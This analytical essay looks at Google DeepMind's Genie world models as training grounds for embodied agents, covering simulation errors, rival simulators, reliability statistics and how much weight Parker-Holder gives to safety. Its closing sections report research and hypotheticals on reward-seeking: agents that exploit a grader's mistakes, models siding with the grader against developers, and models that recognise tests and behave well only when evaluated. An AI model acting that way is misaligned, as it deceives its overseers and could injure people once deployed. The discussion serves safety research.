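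A Popular AI article lists inconsistencies that viewers spotted in Google's Genie 4 footage, including a castle tower that changed from square to round. These anecdotes don't establish how often such errors occur. The article proposes a better test, which involves placing an object behind a wall, walking away, returning to check whether the same object is still there, and counting the failures over many runs. Published results from such a test would be better evidence about Genie's value for training than another demonstration video.

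### Rival ways to simulate the world

Programmable simulators avoid drift because they store the state of the world, so a toolbox stays where it is until something moves it. Researchers can also run the same scene a thousand times, changing only the toolbox's weight, and check each result against exact positions. The SIMA Team uses such checks in its own research environments, where a program can detect whether the agent has lifted a cube.

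Controllers trained in these simulators have also worked on real robots. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a controller entirely in simulation and then used it on a physical hand. As the controller improved, the training program widened the range of conditions, such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers. This is close to the expanding curriculum that Parker-Holder wants, and it didn't need a generated world. However, the hand was unreliable, solving the cube in only 20% of attempts from the hardest starting positions.

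The drawback, as with POET, is that people have to program the variety. Building a thousand different warehouses full of plausible clutter takes a lot of work, whereas Genie can produce a new-looking warehouse from a one-sentence description. Generated worlds may therefore suit training in recognising places and planning routes, while programmed physics may suit gripping and lifting.

Another approach is to predict abstract features of the future instead of pixels. A robot reaching for a toolbox needs to know where the handle will be, but not the exact pattern of scratches on the lid. A model that predicts only a compact summary can leave out the scratches.

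Meta's V-JEPA 2 works this way. Mido Assran and colleagues trained it in 2025 on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot data. To control a robot arm, it predicts the features that would result from various actions, then chooses the actions whose predicted features are closest to those of a picture of the goal. The researchers used it to pick up and place objects with arms in two laboratories where they had collected no training data. The tasks were simple, but they were done on real robots, unlike those in the Genie experiments.

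V-JEPA 2 uses its predictions to plan rather than to generate worlds for another agent to practise in. Genie generates ordinary images, which an agent such as SIMA 2 already takes as input, so the agent can enter a Genie world without changes. People can also watch the images and notice errors in the world, which is much harder with abstract features.

### Are people harder to model than physics?

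Better physics may not be enough for an agent that has to work among people. At the AGI House dinner in May 2026, several researchers argued that physics might not be the main bottleneck, and that modelling humans was the hard part. They said today's systems represent trust, norms and social coordination poorly, which is partly why digital intelligence may stay ahead of embodied intelligence for some time. The guests included Parker-Holder, Jim Fan of NVIDIA, Ben Mildenhall of World Labs and Chris Manning of Stanford, but the published recap doesn't say which guests held this view.

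In a real warehouse, a worker carrying a ladder might stop to let a robot pass, wave it on, or assume that it will stop. The choice depends partly on what the robot has just done. Genie 4 can generate a worker who walks convincingly, but if the generated workers always stepped aside, an agent trained with them would learn to keep going when someone is in its way.

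## How much attention does safety get in his account?

Safety is a small part of what Parker-Holder has said publicly about Genie. His safety remarks concern releasing the model responsibly, avoiding accidents while agents learn, and testing agents before anyone uses them. The 2024 position paper he co-wrote covers much more, including systems that pursue the wrong goals and systems that people can no longer understand.

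### Responsible release

In August 2025, a16z speedrun asked him what it would take, "technically-speaking", to turn Genie 3 from a research preview into a widely available product. He replied that there were many things to work on first and that, most importantly, the team wanted to develop new models and products responsibly. He brought up responsibility himself, since the question was about engineering, but he didn't say what could go wrong.

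The *Genie 3* announcement, which he signed with Fruchter, has a section on responsibility. They wrote that the model's open-ended and real-time capabilities "introduce new challenges for safety and responsibility" and that they had worked closely with DeepMind's Responsible Development & Innovation Team, but they didn't name a particular risk. One likely difficulty is that a company can check an ordinary generated video before anyone sees it, but has to check a Genie world while the user is moving through it. A user could start with a harmless playground and add something harmful by text a few seconds later.

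The main precaution was to limit access to a small group of academics and creators, so that the team could collect feedback and learn about the risks. The host of AI Explained, who attended the press briefing, suspected that Google was worried about what people would do with pictures of celebrities and favourite games. In his *Genie 3* video, he recalled that Google had held back its first Imagen image generator but later offered Imagen 4 to the public and developers, and he expected it to release Genie more widely in time too.

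Project Genie opened to paying American subscribers over 18 less than six months after the Genie 3 preview, and Genie 4 went from selected testers to subscribers in three weeks. DeepMind may have become better at controlling the risks, or may have been in more of a hurry. The age limit is clearly a precaution, but the price and the restriction to one country could have as much to do with computing costs as with safety.

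### Accidents during training

In Google's *Ask a Techspert* interview in 2026, Parker-Holder said that giving agents access to the real world for training "would be dangerous and costly", and that a simulation would provide a testing ground. He also said people could use a simulation to find out what a firefighter's job is like without endangering themselves or anyone else.

This is a good argument about the training period. A robot learning to carry a toolbox will drop it many times, and in a generated warehouse those drops can't injure anyone. But practising in a safe place doesn't ensure that the agent learns safe behaviour. It could learn to rush past generated workers without hurting anyone, then injure someone on its first day in a real warehouse.

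### Can a flawed simulation show that an agent is reliable?

Parker-Holder and Fruchter also wrote in the announcement that Genie 3 could help people evaluate agents and "explore their weaknesses". Users can add events to a world by text, so a tester could spill oil in front of a robot or send a child running across its path. In 2022, Parker-Holder had already talked about using world models to check that an agent avoids disaster in any scenario a model might generate.

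At the August 2025 press briefing, the host of AI Explained asked how agents trained in Genie's worlds could ever be fully reliable when those worlds contain physics errors. In his paraphrase, both leads agreed that this was a real problem, but said that a simulation can show that an agent is unreliable even though it can't guarantee that one is reliable. The host added his own explanation, that an agent that misbehaves in simulation is also liable to do so in the real world. He concluded that his objection and their answer were both right.

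If an agent completes 300 independent runs in generated warehouses without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1%. An agent with a 1% failure rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure.

That isn't a very good rate, since a robot that makes 500 trips a day could still fail about five times a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000. At a minute per run, that is 50 and 500 hours of simulation. A developer could do many runs at once, which is an advantage over testing with physical robots.

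However, the calculation applies only to situations like the simulated ones. Suppose none of the generated warehouses had a wet floor, 5% of real trips cross one, and the agent always slips on them. It would fail on at least 5% of real trips despite its perfect record in simulation. Adding wet floors to the prompts would help only if Genie made them slippery. If the floors looked wet but the robot's wheels gripped them as though they were dry, the agent could complete a million simulated runs without slipping.

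The tester also has to notice the failures. If a Gemini model judges the runs and misses half of all failures, 300 runs with no reported failure support only the claim that the true failure rate is below about 2%.

Showing that an agent is unreliable is harder than the leads suggested, because the simulator may have caused the failure. An agent that fails because the toolbox has drifted out of the scene might succeed in a real warehouse. People would have to watch the recording, work out what went wrong, and try to reproduce the failure in a programmable simulator or with a supervised robot. The AI Explained host favored programmable simulators, such as NVIDIA's Isaac Lab.

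Even so, Genie could be useful for finding faults. A test that produces many false alarms may still be worth running, because checking a false alarm takes an engineer some time, while a missed failure could injure someone. In their answer, the leads don't explain how a developer would decide that an agent is safe enough to use.

### The 2024 paper's safety section

Hughes and colleagues devoted one of their paper's five sections to safety. They predicted that open-ended foundation models would become an "increasingly fertile and safety-critical area of research". They reasoned that an open-ended system is unpredictable by design, and that the right safeguards may depend on how developers build it. They therefore wanted researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together, and considered solving the problems below a minimum requirement. They wrote that a powerful system that still had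 these problems was "not one we should be striving to build".

| Area | What could go wrong | Remedies the paper suggests |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI creates and does | People misuse its discoveries; an agent pursues the wrong goal or exploits a flaw in how its goal is specified | Limit risky exploration; penalise large side effects |
| Human understanding | Its creations become too complex for people to oversee | Automated tools that explain its behaviour; systems designed to teach their observers |
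| Human guidance | The system has no clear objective for people to adjust | Human feedback; systems that point out unexpected and important results |
| Society | New capabilities arrive faster than institutions can respond, or feedback loops cause sudden crises | Prepare in advance; adapt rules quickly |
| The combined system | Parts that are safe separately cause harm together | Monitoring; rapid, coordinated responses; safety measures that improve after failures |

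*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a famous example of an agent learning the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded the agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Nobody could tell the difference during training, because both goals led to the same behaviour.

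The paper's remedies are mostly directions for research. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended search an "ambitiously aggressive form of exploration", so a rule that limits it could also prevent the discoveries that make it worthwhile. They admit that nobody knows how to direct such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. Explaining its behaviour with current methods would take a "formidable" effort in every new field.

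More unusually, Hughes and colleagues count an end to open-endedness as a safety problem. They worry that two systems that each keep making discoveries might interfere with each other until both stop, leaving society unable to respond to new dangers. This makes sense if open-ended AI is helping people solve their problems, but a halt could be safer if the AI is causing most of them.

These warnings apply directly to Genie. The paper also suggests combining world models such as Genie with learned reward models, which score an agent's behaviour, to produce an open-ended curriculum. At sufficient scale, according to the paper, this might lead to agents with "superhuman adaptability" that people could use in the real world. Parker-Holder described a similar plan a year later.

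### Which of these concerns recur in his interviews?

Some of the paper's safety concerns appear in his account in a milder form. Training agents in simulation can limit the risks of exploration. DeepMind released Genie 3 to a small group first, which gave it time to learn about problems before the model spread. This fits the paper's advice on preparing society.

In the a16z speedrun interview and *Ask a Techspert*, Parker-Holder does not discuss the more serious concerns: misuse, loss of control, government rules and alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend). The only mention of alignment on a16z speedrun's page is in a reader's comment.

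There is less evidence about the podcasts. None of the chapters in the DeepMind podcast episode, *Genie 3*, has safety in its title, though Parker-Holder and Fruchter could have discussed it in the chapter called "AGI and the future". Neither TWIML AI's summary of its *Genie 3* episode nor the summary that Midha and colleagues published lists safety as a topic. The four passages that Imbue chose from the 2022 podcast contain nothing about alignment or misuse. Short summaries and highlights can easily leave out a ten-minute conversation, so they are weak evidence that Parker-Holder never raised the subject.

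The paper and the interviews differ most in how they treat simulation. In *Ask a Techspert*, simulation is the safe alternative to the real world. Hughes and colleagues wrote that understanding the dangers becomes critical as AI trains "in broader, more diverse simulations", as well as when it enters the real world. The two positions are compatible, because the interview is about accidents during training and the paper is about what the resulting agent might do. But the interview covers only the benefit of simulated training, not the risk.

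There are innocent explanations. Interviewers at a product launch ask about the product. Parker-Holder may also have had little to do with the paper's safety section. The paper lists Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis as equal contributors and contacts, but doesn't specify who wrote which part. And an agent that can barely find a forklift poses little threat to human control, so it was reasonable to discuss physics errors first.

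That last explanation works less well for the announcement, which presented world models as a step towards AGI. If the model is important because it may lead to AGI, so are the risks of developing AGI. The announcement promised work on risks and mitigations, but described none of the dangers that Parker-Holder's own paper had listed a year earlier.

### Could an unlimited curriculum teach agents to please the judge?

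Recent alignment research gives a reason to worry about varied training in particular. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and six colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and doing it, whether or not the developers wanted it.

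A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer can run only 10,000 practice attempts. Spreading them over 10 generated worlds gives each world 1,000 attempts, which may be enough for the agent to learn a habit that works only there. Spreading them over 1,000 worlds gives each world only 10. In either case, a strategy that works everywhere gets practice in all 10,000 attempts.

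This is partly what Parker-Holder wants, since a wide curriculum is meant to produce general skills. Variety can also correct some wrong goals. For example, running to the right stops working if the coin is in a different place in every level.

But following instructions and seeking a high score from the judge can both work in every world, and they lead to different behaviour only when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose an agent has to put a toolbox on a shelf, and a Gemini model scores the video. The agent might get full marks for holding the toolbox where it only looks as if it is on the shelf. If the judge made this mistake in every warehouse, an "unlimited curriculum" would let the agent keep practising how to exploit it.

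The link to Genie is an inference, because van der Weij and colleagues did not test Genie. Support for the general idea comes partly from *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model to study when reward-seeking emerges. In that model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, if the training is diverse enough. Multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor offsets each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

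Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research concluded that such models may act against their developers' intentions if they expect a higher reward for it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, vigji (2026) reported failing to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model seek reward, and neither experiment involved an agent in a 3D world.

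A reward-seeking agent would also be harder to test. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment evaluations as tests. An agent could similarly recognise a generated world by its flaws, such as objects that change shape. If it behaved well only in worlds it recognised as generated, it could pass all 300 runs and still be dangerous in a real warehouse.

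Researchers could test the concern about variety by training one agent in 10 Genie worlds and another in 1,000, using the same amount of computing power and the same judge. They could then place both agents in new worlds where the judge makes a known mistake and count how often each agent exploits it.
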